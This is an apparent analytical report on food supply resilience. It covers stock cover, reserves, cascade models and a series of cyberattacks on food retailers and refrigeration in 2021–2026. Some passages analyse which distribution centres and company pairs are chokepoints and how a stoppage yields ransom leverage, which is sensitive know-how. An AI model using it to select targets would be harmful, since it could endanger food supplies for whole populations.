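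Warehouses hold more. Grocery retailers had roughly ten days of stock in their warehouses, according to Full Fact's *Is the UK's food supply hanging in the balance?* (2013), which used industry estimates that the government had published. The estimates, now more than a decade old, assumed normal demand and no new supply. They left out some smaller retailers and foods that do not go through warehouse storage, such as fresh and chilled produce.

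A newer survey suggests that firms have little slack. Logistics Matters' *Lean logistics networks risk weakening UK food supply resilience* (2026) reports that 52 percent of firms had less than 25 percent contingency or safety stock, and that 43 percent had no other site that could send out goods if their main warehouse failed. SCALA, the consultancy behind the survey, sells advice on such problems, but the respondents were senior supply chain managers with no obvious reason to make their own firms look weak.

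A city's stock cover depends on which step in the supply chain has failed. Suppose homes hold three days of food and warehouses hold ten. If imports stop but the warehouses keep working, the city has 13 days of food. If a lock-out stops the warehouses, the city has only the three days in homes plus whatever is on shop shelves. If staff can pick and ship 30 percent of the normal volume by hand, the food in homes lasts 4.3 days, or 7.5 if the city also rations food to 70 percent of normal consumption. An operator that controls the warehouse software can therefore cut the city's stock cover by more than three quarters without removing any food.

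### National reserves

Some governments store food for much longer emergencies. Finland owns grain reserves that cover about nine months of consumption and pays private companies to store them, according to the National Audit Office. Switzerland has enough to feed its population for three months and is increasing this to a year, Lang and colleagues report. Norway stopped storing grain in 2005 and began again with 30,000 tonnes for 2024 and 2025, according to Swissinfo. That is 5.4 kilograms for each of its 5.6 million inhabitants, or about nine days of a person's energy needs.

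Britain once had reserves too. Lang and colleagues interviewed someone who recalled government depots of flour, fats and sugar, set up in response to wartime shortages and kept into the Cold War. The government sold the stockpiles in the late 1970s and early 1980s, expecting the big retailers to hold enough stock across the country. The retailers then moved to just-in-time delivery and never built up those stocks.

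Before nine months of grain can supply people with bread, someone has to mill the grain, bake with the flour and deliver the loaves, and each step may use the systems that have stopped. Sweden, which has started to rebuild its reserves, is considering mobile mills for this reason. A grain reserve is most useful in a long war or trade embargo, when there is time to arrange milling, baking and delivery. It would help much less in a city whose warehouses had been locked for three days.

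### Nine meals from anarchy

Public warnings about food often assume that stocks will last three days. The saying that people are only "nine meals from anarchy" is much older than just-in-time delivery. The blog post *A Writer* (2020) traces it to the American journalist Alfred Henry Lewis, who used a version of it in *Cosmopolitan* in March 1906. A century later it had become a warning about British supermarkets. Another blog post, *Nine meals from anarchy* (2008), credits it to Lord Cameron of Dillington, a farmer and former head of the government's Countryside Agency. Simms's lecture for the New Economics Foundation, *Nine Meals from Anarchy* (2008), connected the saying with dependence on oil. The publisher's summary of the lecture describes petrol stations running dry and supermarket shelves bare within three days.

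The number does not seem to come from any measurement. In June 2013 the chair of a parliamentary committee said that the UK was never more than a few days from a significant food shortage. When Full Fact asked for the evidence, the committee pointed to testimony by Tim Lang, lead author of *Just in Case*, that British food is all "on the motorway". Lang could not supply specific figures. Full Fact concluded that the claim was not well established, and the ten days of warehouse stock are evidence against it.

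Three days is still a reasonable guess for how long some foods, such as chilled chicken, would last. It is also reasonable for food in general in some failures, such as when warehouses hold plenty but cannot ship it. It is too short for tinned and dry food in a city with working warehouses.

The "anarchy" in the saying has even less support. Hungry people might riot long before they starved, but recent British shortages didn't test this because the country never ran out of food. According to BBK, a person can go three weeks without food if necessary but only four days without liquid, so thirst would be the more urgent problem in a power cut that also stopped the water pumps.

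### How a failure spreads

Stock cover measures how long one place can last on its own stocks. The size of a stoppage also depends on how many other places it reaches, and failures in food supply spread in at least three ways.

A missing input can stop a factory, even if it is cheap and obscure. Food companies use carbon dioxide throughout the supply chain, and shortages in years such as 2018 and 2022 forced British manufacturers to stop or change production and caused animal welfare problems at slaughterhouses. Defra's *United Kingdom Food Security Report 2024* (2024) warns about inputs that come from a few suppliers, such as calcium carbonate from France and sunflower oil from Ukraine. Britain imported about 300,000 tonnes of sunflower oil a year before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and 224,000 tonnes in 2023. Some processors ran short for a time, and manufacturers switched to other oils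 such as rapeseed.

Power, payments and software are inputs too, but competing companies often share them. If a sausage factory closes, shops can buy from its rivals, but a power failure closes the rivals as well, so having many suppliers does not help.

Shared services can also bring each other down. In the Italian blackout of 2003, power stations and the communication network that controlled them each depended on the other. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev and colleagues, 2010) uses this example and models two networks in which every point needs a working partner in the other. When a power station fails, it disables a communication point, which may disable another power station, and so on. If each point has four links on average, placed at random, a single network keeps a large connected part until about 75 percent of its points have gone, while two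 interdependent networks collapse suddenly after a loss of about 39 percent.

The model is harsher than reality because a point fails as soon as it loses its partner, whereas real warehouses and phone masts may have batteries or generators that give them some holding time. But planners can easily miss the connections between systems. The National Audit Office found that in a 2023 British government exercise simulating a national power cut, departments responded separately and gave little thought to how much they relied on each other's work.

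When one route fails, its traffic moves to the others, which may not have the capacity to carry it. In the SCALA survey, 71 percent of firms could increase their UK warehouse capacity by no more than 25 percent. Suppose five warehouses each normally ship 100 units and could ship at most 125. If one fails, the other four can still ship all 500, but with no spare capacity if something breaks down. If two fail, the remaining three can ship only 375, and a quarter of the food does not arrive.

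About 18 percent of the food, feed and drink that Britain imports comes through the Short Straits, the crossings between south-east England and northern France. The share is much higher for foods that spoil. In 2023 it was 39 percent for meat and 42 percent for dairy products and eggs, according to Defra. If the crossings closed, importers could send grain through another port a week later, but they might have to throw away chilled meat.

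Customers can overload a supply system even when no part of it has failed. Burgos and Ivanov (2021) simulated in detail a food retail chain with 28 supermarkets and three distribution centres during the pandemic. According to the summary in *Propagation of disruptions in supply networks of essential goods* (Schueller, Diem and colleagues, 2022), surges in demand and supplier closures did the most damage, while transport problems mattered little.

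### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, shortly after 12:30 p.m., mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity. Engineers restored power region by region, and most customers had it back by early the next morning.

Shops still had food, but for several hours many people could not buy it. Card terminals and cash machines stopped working in many places, and mobile phone networks faded as their backup batteries ran down. Many shops closed. Some supermarkets stayed open on generators, and small shops that could open their tills and add up by hand sold to customers who had cash. People queued for bottled water, tinned food and batteries.

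The blackout was too short to test how long food would last, because almost every household had enough for one day. But it showed how quickly the loss of one service can disable others, as shops lost lighting, refrigeration, communications and card payments within hours. Cash was the most useful fallback, but only for people who had some with them and for shops whose staff could still take it. Wealthier households without cash were briefly no better off than poor ones, because they couldn't spend the money in their bank accounts.

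Nobody was withholding the electricity to get something. An operator that could cause a similar stoppage and end it at will would have had very little leverage on that first afternoon, because most people would not have run short of food until the power had been off for days. Hospitals, water supplies and chilled stock would have come under pressure sooner.

### Which businesses matter most

A few businesses in a food network can matter far more than the rest. Schueller and colleagues measured this for pork in Austria, with data they assembled in a joint project with the country's agriculture ministry. Their network has 22,938 business premises, connected by 44,355 supply links:

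| Type of premises | Number |
|---|---|
| Farms, livestock traders and animal transporters | 15,953 |
| Supermarkets | 3,525 |
| Meat processors | 2,687 |
| Slaughterhouses | 749 |
| Supermarket distribution centres | 24 |

The supermarkets belong to four chains that together hold more than 90 percent of the market. The researchers also included pork consumers, grouped into 116 administrative districts, and assumed that they shop in their own district.

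Official records showed the movements of live pigs between farms and slaughterhouses in the second half of 2020. One supermarket chain with about a quarter of the market provided data on its distribution centres' daily deliveries. The team had to estimate the links for the other chains. They assigned each supermarket to its chain's distribution centre for the same federal state and drew delivery volumes at random from the pattern in the known data.

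The simulation closes one business completely and follows the loss downstream. At each step, every buyer's output falls in proportion to the supply it has lost:

buyer's output = sum over its suppliers of (supplier's normal share of the buyer's purchases × supplier's current output)

Outputs are again shares of normal. If a processor gets 60 percent of its pork from a slaughterhouse whose output has halved, and the rest from unaffected suppliers, its output is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. It then delivers 30 percent less to its own buyers. The calculation repeats until the outputs stop changing, and the result is the share of its usual pork that each district still gets.

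Schueller and colleagues counted a district as critically short if it had less than 66 percent of its normal supply. They ranked every business by the share of the population that its closure would push below this line. They also measured the total volume lost, which can give a very different ranking because a 10 percent loss of pork may leave everyone with slightly less or a tenth of the population with none.

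In the model, closing the riskiest distribution centre cut the national pork supply by only 10 percent, but almost all of the loss fell on Vienna. Supply dropped below the critical line for nearly two million people, about 20 percent of the country's population, and a few districts lost about 60 percent of their pork. Closing a large slaughterhouse cut the national supply by 6 percent but pushed no district below the line, because the slaughterhouse sold to many processors, which supplied different chains.

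Only about 30 of the 22,938 premises could cause a critical shortage for a sizeable number of people. About 20 were distribution centres, and ten of these could each affect more than 5 percent of the population. The others were five slaughterhouses and five meat processors, the worst of which could affect around 7 percent. No farm was critical, and a single supermarket was critical in only one district, which had very few inhabitants.

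These numbers support the farmer objection, since Austria could lose any one farm with no noticeable effect on its food supply. The chokepoints are in the middle of the chain, where thousands of farms supply 24 distribution centres that serve thousands of shops. Retailers are also automating the handling of goods at these centres. In Britain, by contrast, Defra had not designated any single food site as critical, because it thought that competitors and alternative routes would make up for the loss of a site. Late in 2025 it began to reconsider, starting with supermarket distribution centres, according to the National Audit Office.

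The Austrian result depends partly on the researchers' assumption, made to fill gaps in their data, that supermarkets use their chain's centre in the same state. This assumption makes the damage from closing a centre local. If other centres regularly deliver across state borders, the effect on Vienna would be smaller.

The simulation also closes only one building at a time, whereas a failure of ordering software could stop every distribution centre in a chain. A district falls below the 66 percent line if it loses suppliers that normally provide more than 34 percent of its pork. As a rough estimate, losing one chain with a quarter of the market in every district would not push any district below the line. If two such chains shared software that failed, every district would be left with half its pork, and the whole country would be critically short. Market shares vary between Austria's federal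 states, so even one chain could cause critical shortages where its share is large.

### Diverse suppliers and dangerous pairs

Having diverse suppliers protects cities against some shocks. Gomez, Mejia and colleagues (2021), in *Supply chain diversity buffers cities against food shocks*, studied 284 American cities from 2012 to 2015, when severe droughts hit the Great Plains and the western states. They tracked yearly inflows of crops, live animals, animal feed and meat, and counted a food shock when a city's inflow of any one of these fell below its four-year average by more than a set threshold, between 3 and 15 percent.

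They scored the diversity of each city's trading partners on a scale from 0 to 1. The score combines five indicators and uses Shannon diversity, a measure from ecology that rises when there are more kinds of supplier and when the city's purchases are spread more evenly among them. The chance of a shock fell steeply as diversity rose, following this curve:

probability of a shock = exp(−k × (D − D₀))

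D is the diversity score, and the researchers fitted k and D₀ separately for each size of shock. In the model, a city with a score of 0.2 has a 25 percent chance each year of losing 15 percent or more of one type of food, and the chance falls to 5 percent in a city with a score of 0.8. Diversity also reduced the risk of shocks to two or more types of food at once. Los Angeles, whose suppliers are unusually varied, would lose an estimated 23.5 percent in a once-in-a-century shock, compared with about 27 percent in other Californian cities.

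The pattern held when Gomez and colleagues allowed for changes in demand, but the study compares cities and does not test what happens when a city changes its suppliers. Its yearly data also cannot show a stoppage of a few days, because a city that received no food one week and caught up the next would appear to have had a normal year.

A fault in shared software could stop food from every region at once, whereas a drought hits only some regions. The researchers therefore go too far when they present the model as valid in principle for any kind of hazard.

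*Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk* (2026) uses data on supply links between companies in all industries in Ecuador to examine what happens when companies fail at the same time. In the worst case, the failure of two or more companies together did 257 times as much damage as the sum of their separate failures. Only 0.14 percent of pairs did more than four times the damage.

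For example, a dairy might buy bottles from two factories, each of which could supply all it needs. Losing either factory would barely affect the dairy, but losing both would stop it completely. The sum of the separate losses is close to zero, so the ratio of the joint loss to that sum is enormous. A ratio of 257 does not by itself mean a national disaster, because 257 times a tiny loss may still be small.

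Dangerous pairs are rare, so two companies that fail by chance will almost never be one of the worst pairs. This is less reassuring about a deliberate stoppage, because someone who wants leverage can choose which companies to stop. The Ecuador study includes a simple method for finding the most dangerous combinations. Governments could use it to decide what to protect, but an intruder with the same data could use it to select targets. Detailed data on who supplies whom are hard to get, which offers some protection for now.

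Changing who buys from whom may reduce the risk that a stoppage spreads. *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring* (2025) uses a method from statistical physics to rearrange supply links so that one company's failure does less harm to the rest, while each company still gets what it needs for production. It discusses whether governments could encourage such changes with market incentives and a few targeted interventions. Contracts, quality checks and transport costs make switching suppliers harder in practice than in a computer model, and a change that makes the whole network safer may not benefit the company that pays for it.

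### What the models leave out

In the simulations, companies mostly do not adapt after a failure. In the Austrian model, a supermarket that loses half its pork supply sells half as much pork, and the surviving slaughterhouses do not add a shift. Shoppers do not buy chicken or beans instead, and they do not drive to the next district, although Schueller and colleagues expect that real shoppers would make the trip. The model also has no stocks, and its steps have no length in days, so it can show who would run short but not when.

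These omissions probably make the shortages look worse than they would be, but others make them look milder. The Austrian data exclude packaging, and the researchers note that a single packaging manufacturer supplying several large plants could be highly critical. The analysis also leaves out power, payments, software, overloading at the surviving warehouses and panic buying.

Past disruptions suggest that improvisation helps a great deal in keeping food available. The National Audit Office found that British food businesses kept food broadly available through the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and recent cyberattacks, mostly without much help from the government. They switched suppliers, used different routes and limited how much each customer could buy. During the pandemic, the government relaxed the limits on drivers' hours and suspended parts of competition law so that supermarkets could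 coordinate. Full Fact reports that researchers at Cranfield University interviewed senior managers of food businesses after the British fuel protests of 2000 and concluded that retailers had coped well. The managers may have judged their own performance generously.

Food stayed available in Britain but became less affordable, with prices rising by 19.2 percent in the year to March 2023, largely because of higher costs and conditions on world markets. A model that counts only tonnes of food would show no shortage in a city that has enough food but where some people cannot afford it.

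In most of these disruptions, managers who improvised could still telephone a new supplier, look up their stock, send a truck and pay for the goods. A stoppage of shared software or power would take away some of these tools. The National Audit Office points out that neither the government nor the industry has faced a catastrophic failure of food supply, and Defra is less confident about how businesses would cope over the next five to ten years.

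Few of the people who would have to improvise in such a failure have been involved in preparing for it. Food companies took part in only one of the seven relevant government exercises between 2023 and 2025, and businesses had not seen the plan that Defra expects to use in an emergency. A local official told Lang and colleagues that the area's emergency planners had to become a logistics operation during the pandemic and never talked to the supermarkets because they did not have time.

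## What happened when automated food systems were stopped

In October 2026, managers at Albert Heijn, the largest supermarket chain in the Netherlands, had to improvise without most of their software. The chain has about 38 percent of the Dutch supermarket market and seven large distribution centres, according to Cooperativa's *"Incidente de ciberseguridad" deja estantes vacíos en supermercados neerlandeses* (2026). Its owner, the Dutch-Belgian group Ahold Delhaize, also owns the Belgian chain Delhaize and several American chains, including Food Lion and Stop & Shop.

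### Albert Heijn without its ordering software

On Sunday 11 October, Ahold Delhaize detected suspicious activity in its network and switched off systems to keep an intruder from getting further. The company's own shutdown took down websites, apps, customer service and home delivery, and stopped work at several distribution centres. The tills kept working and the shops stayed open, so The Brussels Times' *'A louse in a house'* goes a little too far in describing a shutdown of the group's entire digital infrastructure.

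The distribution centres had plenty of food, but staff could not work out where to send it. Daan Heijnk, editor-in-chief of the Dutch trade publication Distrifood, told The Brussels Times that Albert Heijn's shops hold no stock and rely on same-day deliveries. Work at the Tilburg distribution centre largely stopped on Monday, and managers sent staff home at about noon on Tuesday, according to Omroep Brabant's *Expert slaat alarm na problemen Albert Heijn*.

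Fresh food ran out first. On Tuesday morning a large shop in Utrecht had no strawberries, spinach or white mushrooms, and a shelf stacker there said no lorries had come on Monday. Metro's *Lege schappen in meerdere winkels van Albert Heijn* (2026) reported that other shops in Utrecht, Rotterdam and Tilburg were still well stocked. By Wednesday one Tilburg shop had no fresh milk and another had no eggs. Albert Heijn expected supplies of bread, frozen food and long-life goods to hold out better.

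Sales estimates, a rough measure of how much food was missing, suggest that Albert Heijn's shops still sold at least three quarters of their usual amount. Laurens Sloot, a professor of retailing at the University of Groningen, estimated that the shops normally take about €360 million a week and lost 20 to 25 percent of that in the first week. Online sales, normally about €40 million a week, fell to zero. Another expert, Erik Hemmes, put the average drop in shop sales at only 10 percent over a week and a half. IamExpat's *Albert Heijn faces €150 million sales hit after cyberattack* reports both estimates, which the two experts considered very uncertain.

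Staff kept some food moving by guessing, but this was a poor fallback. Distribution centres sent out goods without knowing what the shops needed, so one shop might have shelves full of bananas and no other fruit, and another only red peppers. In Bergen op Zoom, employees spread the available vegetables over several shelves to hide the gaps, according to Omroep Brabant's *Lege schappen bij Albert Heijn*. Staff also counted stock by hand, which Sloot described as expensive hours that bring in no sales.

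Belgian shops did better because they had another way to get stock. When the Tilburg centre stopped, the Albert Heijn shops it usually supplies in Belgium brought in stock from other Dutch centres. A spokesperson said customers would barely have noticed. At Delhaize, shop operators could order through an older system from Friday 16 October while the usual one stayed offline, according to The Brussels Times' *Albert Heijn to resume online orders on Friday*. An older system that takes five days to bring back is still useful for ordering tinned food, but most fresh fish would have spoiled by then.

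Recovery took very different lengths of time depending on the service:

| Date in October 2026 | What came back |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 | Albert Heijn's distribution centres began restarting, and deliveries of long-life food resumed |
| Thursday 15 | The centres were working again, but shops in several cities still lacked some fresh food |
| Saturday 17 | Online orders at Delhaize in Belgium |
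| Sunday 18 | Albert Heijn's website and app, without grocery ordering |
| Friday 23 | Home delivery, gradually |

Home delivery was unavailable for 11 full days, while the worst of the warehouse stoppage lasted about three. The American chains' websites were still offline on 19 October, according to IBTimes UK's *Supermarket Cyber Incident Leaves Online Shoppers Facing at Least 11 Days*. A household that relied on delivery, for example because someone in it could not walk to a shop, faced a stoppage almost four times as long as other customers.

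Estimates of the cost rose quickly. On 14 October experts put the damage at about €10 million, and a week later Sloot and Hemmes put the missed sales at €120 to €150 million. In November the company said it expected to lose €200 to €250 million in fourth-quarter sales across the group (Perrin, Rhodes and Palmen, 2026, *Hacker-Angriff kostet Supermarkt-Riesen Ahold Millionen*). It also expected its underlying operating profit to be €75 to €100 million lower, not counting the cost of responding to the attack and restoring systems (The Brussels Times, 2026, *Cyberattack to cost Ahold Delhaize up to €250 million in lost sales*).

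The lost sales are about 1 percent of the group's quarterly sales, but the lost profit is 8 to 11 percent of its third-quarter operating profit. Each euro of lost sales cost roughly 40 cents of profit, about ten times the group's usual margin of 4 percent, because the group still had to pay for rent and electricity and some food spoiled. The share price still rose 2.4 percent on the day of the announcement, because third-quarter results had been better than expected and analysts considered the disruption temporary.

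Nobody has publicly claimed the intrusion or made a demand, though a private demand remains possible. Margaret Versteden-van Duijn, who runs Ahold Delhaize's European business, denied rumours that hackers were holding data for payment. The company blames malicious outsiders and has found no evidence that they stole customers' data. The Dutch broadcaster NOS reported suspicious traffic from servers in the United States, Poland, Moldova and Turkey, but intruders often rent or hijack servers abroad, so the locations do not identify them. In early December the police said they would have nothing more to report until the new year, according to Nieuws.nl's *Cyberaanval Ahold* (2026).

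The group had already faced extortion once. Ahold Delhaize USA Services (2025) confirmed that an intruder got into the systems of the group's American branch in November 2024 and took files. The ransomware gang INC Ransom later threatened to publish six terabytes of data unless the company met its undisclosed demands, according to Tweakers' *Hackers dreigen data van Ahold die in november gestolen werd openbaar*. Because that threat relied on embarrassing documents and would have worked equally well against a law firm, it is little evidence about dependence on food.

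### Spoiled food in France

On the night Ahold Delhaize was shutting down its systems, intruders raised the defrosting temperatures of refrigeration equipment at about 700 sites in France, so that the equipment heated food instead of cooling it. The attack hit shops belonging to Casino, Leclerc, Coopérative U, Metro, Carrefour and Intermarché, along with several small butchers, a slaughterhouse and some food factories. At least 15 fires broke out. These figures come from *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), a report by the French government's Centre de Coordination des Crises Cyber.

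The first reports counted 250 to 350 supermarkets, according to Playtech's *Franța a găsit vinovații pentru atacurile cibernetice care au provocat incendii* (2026). French officials have not publicly explained why the later count was 700. That count covers sites of any kind, but the crisis centre describes the 700 as retail sites and mentions butchers and factories as further victims, so they cannot account for much of the increase. More likely, the chains discovered and reported damage separately over the following weeks. The official figure may also include shops where intruders reached the equipment but staff saved the food.

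Supermarket employees carted spoiled meat and melted ice cream to large waste containers in the hours after the attack, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. They could remove the spoiled food by hand but not save it. Nobody has published figures for the total food lost or for how long the shops took to repair their refrigerators and restock. The shops' suppliers were still working, so a shop could order more food once it had a repaired refrigerator.

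Estimates of the cost differ by about a factor of ten. Xinhua's *La France accuse l'Iran d'être responsable de la cyberattaque contre les frigos* (2026) cites an estimate of several million euros from the French broadcaster BFMTV. menow.fr's *Frigos de supermarchés piratés* cites the foreign ministry's figure of several tens of millions in lost food. If the loss was €30 million, the average site lost about €43,000 of food, which is plausible for a supermarket that had to empty all its refrigerators and freezers but high for a small butcher. The lower estimate would fit better if many sites lost only part of their stock. The ministry's figure is probably more accurate because it had a month longer to collect reports than the first journalists, although it also had a diplomatic reason to emphasise the damage.

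On 9 November France blamed the attack on Shahid Kaveh, a unit of the Revolutionary Guards, which are a branch of Iran's armed forces. The crisis centre's evidence includes computer infrastructure that the attackers had also used to scout other industrial equipment, in a way the centre associates with the unit. The centre also found traces of Farsi, and a news outlet that it connects to the unit publicised the attack on 13 October. The infrastructure is the strongest public evidence, because traces of a language are easy to plant and an outlet can publicise an attack it had no part in. Three people told Reuters that Microsoft had privately linked Iran to the attack at least two weeks before France's announcement.

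Iran's foreign ministry called the accusation malicious and baseless, according to Xinhua's *L'Iran rejette les accusations françaises d'implication dans une cyberattaque* (2026). No demand has become public.

### The November attacks

A second wave began on Monday 2 November. Refrigerators and freezers failed in shops from Sweden to Belgium, and staff again had to throw food away. Reuters counted more than 100 affected establishments. The wave reached at least 11 European countries and included British meat suppliers, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *France Attributes Supermarket Refrigeration Sabotage to Iran's IRGC* (2026). One hundred establishments across 11 countries is an average of about nine per country, so nearly all shoppers would have had another shop to go to.

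Intruders also got into refrigeration equipment that a contractor supplied to the French national blood service. Employees quickly noticed the rising temperature and moved some of the blood to other cold stores. TechRadar's *France accuses Iran of supermarket freezer hacking* (2026) reports no serious consequences for the blood service's operations. The supermarkets, by contrast, had no one watching the temperature on the night of 11 October and nowhere else to put their stock.

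No government had publicly attributed the November wave by 10 November. France's accusation against Iran covers only the October attack. Asked whether Iran had also attacked the blood service's contractor, the foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said it was too early to answer because investigations were still under way, according to Boursorama's *Cyberattaque contre des frigos* (2026). The authorities also had not established whether the attacks in Sweden, Belgium, Ireland and Romania were connected, according to Adevărul's *Franța acuză Iranul de atacul cibernetic care a afectat sute de supermarketuri*. The effects look the same, but the October attack had been in the news for three weeks, so somebody else could have copied it.

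Similar uncertainty surrounds shops on American military bases, where refrigerators and freezers warmed up overnight during the summer of 2026 and food spoiled. American officials suspect Iran, but the Pentagon has not confirmed a cyberattack, according to MTPR's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026). In Israel, a group calling itself Cyber Isnaad Front claimed to have sabotaged a food-processing plant that spring. It printed threatening messages on the plant's own printers and released a propaganda video. The French crisis centre considers the group a front for Shahid Kaveh. The group clearly wanted attention, but it is not known to have asked for anything in return for stopping.

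### Five years of stoppages at other companies

The meat company JBS is the clearest case of a food company paying a ransom. On 30 May 2021 it found ransomware in its systems, and its beef plants in the United States stopped, along with operations in Australia and Canada. JBS normally slaughtered roughly a fifth of American cattle. On 1 June, US packers as a whole slaughtered an estimated 22 percent fewer cattle than a week earlier, so JBS' competitors did not make up the difference that day. Manual work did little to keep the plants going, but the company restored its systems from its backup servers. It announced on 3 June that all its plants were running and that it had lost less than one day's production. On 9 June it disclosed that it had paid the equivalent of $11 million. The FBI blamed REvil, a Russian-speaking gang.

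In the same year, an attack on a smaller company left the supermarket chain Albert Heijn short of packaged cheese. Hackers disabled the warehouse and transport systems of Bakker Logistiek, a Dutch firm that delivered for more than 300 customers in the Benelux countries and Germany. Its staff had to process every order by hand, according to de Volkskrant's *Kaasschaarste bij Albert Heijn na hack leverancier*. The firm at first expected no empty shelves because it had loads ready from before the attack, but these soon ran out. Some shops still lacked packaged cheese a week and a half after the attack. Another chain, Plus, suffered less because Bakker delivered only some of its goods and the rest came from its own distribution centre, according to NU.nl's *Nog steeds lege kaasschappen bij Albert Heijn, storing treft ook Plus*.

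In April 2025 hackers attacked two British retailers within days of each other. One of them, Marks and Spencer, stopped taking online orders for clothing and home goods for 46 days. Its food shops stayed open with gaps on the shelves, while staff used manual processes that added to waste and transport costs. In May the company told investors that it expected the attack to reduce its operating profit by about £300 million before insurance and savings. It later received £100 million from insurers. Its chairman told a parliamentary committee that the attack involved ransomware but would not say whether the company had paid a ransom.

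Co-op, a grocery chain with many small shops, switched off some of its systems early. This reportedly kept the hackers from installing ransomware, and the chain recovered faster than Marks and Spencer, according to Cybernews' *European supermarket giant limits operations amidst cyberattack*. The comparison is not quite fair, since Marks and Spencer's longest outage was in online clothing. Co-op still had empty shelves for weeks, lost £206 million in sales and estimated that the attack cut its half-year profit by £80 million. The hackers stole the personal data of 6.5 million members and sent the company extortion messages. Co-op prioritised shops in remote places, including Scottish islands, where it may be the only sizeable grocer.

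United Natural Foods, an American wholesaler and the main distributor to Whole Foods supermarkets, found intruders in its systems on 5 June 2025 and took systems offline. Staff used workarounds but could fill only some customers' orders. The company restored electronic ordering and invoicing about three weeks later. It told investors that the attack would reduce its sales for the year by $350 to $400 million and its net income by $50 to $60 million. Competing shops shared this wholesaler, so many of them had gaps on their shelves at once, much as Bakker's failure had affected both Albert Heijn and Plus.

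Asahi, Japan's best-known brewer, which also makes soft drinks and food, took the longest to recover. Ransomware stopped its ordering and shipping systems in Japan on 29 September 2025. The breweries restarted within days, while employees took orders by telephone and fax. Electronic ordering resumed only in December, and the company expected normal deliveries in February 2026. In October its soft-drink sales in Japan were about 40 percent lower than a year earlier, although beer sales stayed above 90 percent of their usual level. A gang called Qilin claimed responsibility for the attack. Asahi's president said in November that the company had not paid a ransom.

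| Case | What stopped | Work by hand | Recovery | Cost | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JBS, 2021 | Meat plants | Little | About 4 days | Less than a day's output, plus the ransom | Yes; $11 million paid |
| Bakker Logistiek, 2021 | Warehouse and transport systems | Order processing | More than a week | Not published | Not disclosed |
| Marks and Spencer, 2025 | Online orders, some food supply | Stock and deliveries | 46 days for online orders | About £300 million in profit before insurance | Ransomware; payment not disclosed |
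| Co-op, 2025 | Ordering and other systems | Allocation to remote shops | Several weeks | £206 million in sales | Yes; no known payment |
| United Natural Foods, 2025 | Wholesale ordering | Some orders | About 3 weeks | $350–400 million in sales | None disclosed |
| Asahi, 2025 | Ordering and shipping | Telephone and fax orders | More than 2 months | Soft-drink sales down about 40% in October | Ransomware; company says it did not pay |
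| Albert Heijn and sister chains, 2026 | Distribution centres, online orders | Guesswork, stock counts | About 3 days for warehouses, 11 for delivery | €200–250 million in sales | None public |
| French refrigeration, October 2026 | Cooling at about 700 sites | Removing spoiled food | Not published | Millions to tens of millions of euros | None public |
| European refrigeration, November 2026 | Cooling at more than 100 sites | Moving stock and removing food | Not published | Not published | None public |

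The costs are hard to compare, because lost sales cost a company much less than the same amount of lost profit. Recovery times also measure different things. Asahi could brew beer again within days, but that was of limited use until it could take orders and ship the beer.

### When a stoppage gives someone leverage

The refrigeration attacks show that an intruder can ruin food in hundreds of places overnight. They are much weaker evidence that such attacks give bargaining power. No attacker is known to have demanded anything, and an attacker cannot offer to reverse the damage because spoiled meat cannot be made safe again. A government that denies an attack also cannot easily offer to stop in return for concessions.

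A state might still gain leverage from sabotage without stating a demand. Iran has been at war since February 2026, which gives it many reasons to put pressure on Western governments, and French officials can guess what it wants from them without being told. The spoiled food then shows them what further attacks could do. Experts interviewed by NPR, the American public broadcaster, saw the refrigerator attacks as a likely attempt to reassert Iranian power abroad. However, no French concession has become public. The attack also had drawbacks for Iran, since France summoned its ambassador, sought European sanctions and reserved the right to retaliate in secret.

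JBS did pay, which makes its case the best evidence that a food stoppage can produce leverage. But most of its plants were already working by then, and the company said it paid to prevent further problems and protect its data. The $11 million payment was also small for a company with annual sales of more than $50 billion, equal to about two hours of sales.

Under Nash's formula, a gang that loses nothing by refusing a deal and has no costs in restoring the system would get half of what the victim saves by paying. JBS paid $11 million, so by this formula it would have valued the deal at about $22 million. That is far less than a long closure of its plants would have cost, which fits the company's account that it was recovering without the gang's help. The estimate is rough because the formula's strong assumptions are unlikely to have held.

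Working backups give a company a fallback, which lowers the ransom just as the invented city's fallback lowered the price of food. Switching systems off early can also help. Ahold Delhaize's precautionary shutdown cost it a great deal, but the intruder didn't control the shutdown and so may have had no access to sell back. Muhammad Yahya Patel, an adviser at the security firm Huntress, told Cybernews that pressure to restore service quickly works in the attackers' favour, which makes early shutdowns an important defence. This defence works only if the company can restart its systems itself. If a supplier locked it out, the company would have to negotiate to regain access.

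The known cases probably understate how often stoppages lead to payments. A company that pays a ransom quickly may have only a short, unexplained outage and never mention the payment, whereas it would struggle to hide burning refrigerators. Marks and Spencer has refused to say whether it paid, so it may or may not have. For the same reason, the lack of a public demand at Albert Heijn is only weak evidence that no demand was made, at least until the police publish their findings.

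Even a paid ransom shows leverage over a company, which is different from leverage over the people who eat its food. Ahold Delhaize expected to lose €75 to €100 million in profit, or about €6 to €8 million for each of the roughly 12 days of disruption. If an intruder could have ended the disruption a week early, the company would have saved about €50 million, and an even split would have given the intruder €25 million. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the daily losses were certainly larger at the start than at the end. The estimate depends on the company's losses and not on whether anyone went hungry, so it would be the same for a clothing retailer with the same losses.

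### Open shops and busy rivals

Dutch customers could shop elsewhere. Jumbo, the online grocer Picnic, Lidl and Plus all had more business, and on 14 October Jumbo said it had no problems with availability. Sloot's estimates imply that Albert Heijn lost €110 to €130 million of its usual €400 million in sales in the first week, or about 30 percent. Albert Heijn had 38 percent of the market, so this was about 11 percent of all Dutch supermarket sales. If shoppers had bought all of it from other chains, those chains would have had to sell about 18 percent more than usual, but some people instead bought frozen vegetables at Albert Heijn or ate what they had at home.

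By the same arithmetic, if Albert Heijn had sold nothing, its rivals would have needed to sell 61 percent more to replace it. Paul Moers, a Dutch supermarket expert, told Omroep Brabant that rivals could not handle the extra demand if the trouble lasted longer than a week. This is one expert's judgement, and the stoppage ended too soon to test it, but it is plausible because most of the British warehouses in the SCALA survey had less than 25 percent spare capacity.

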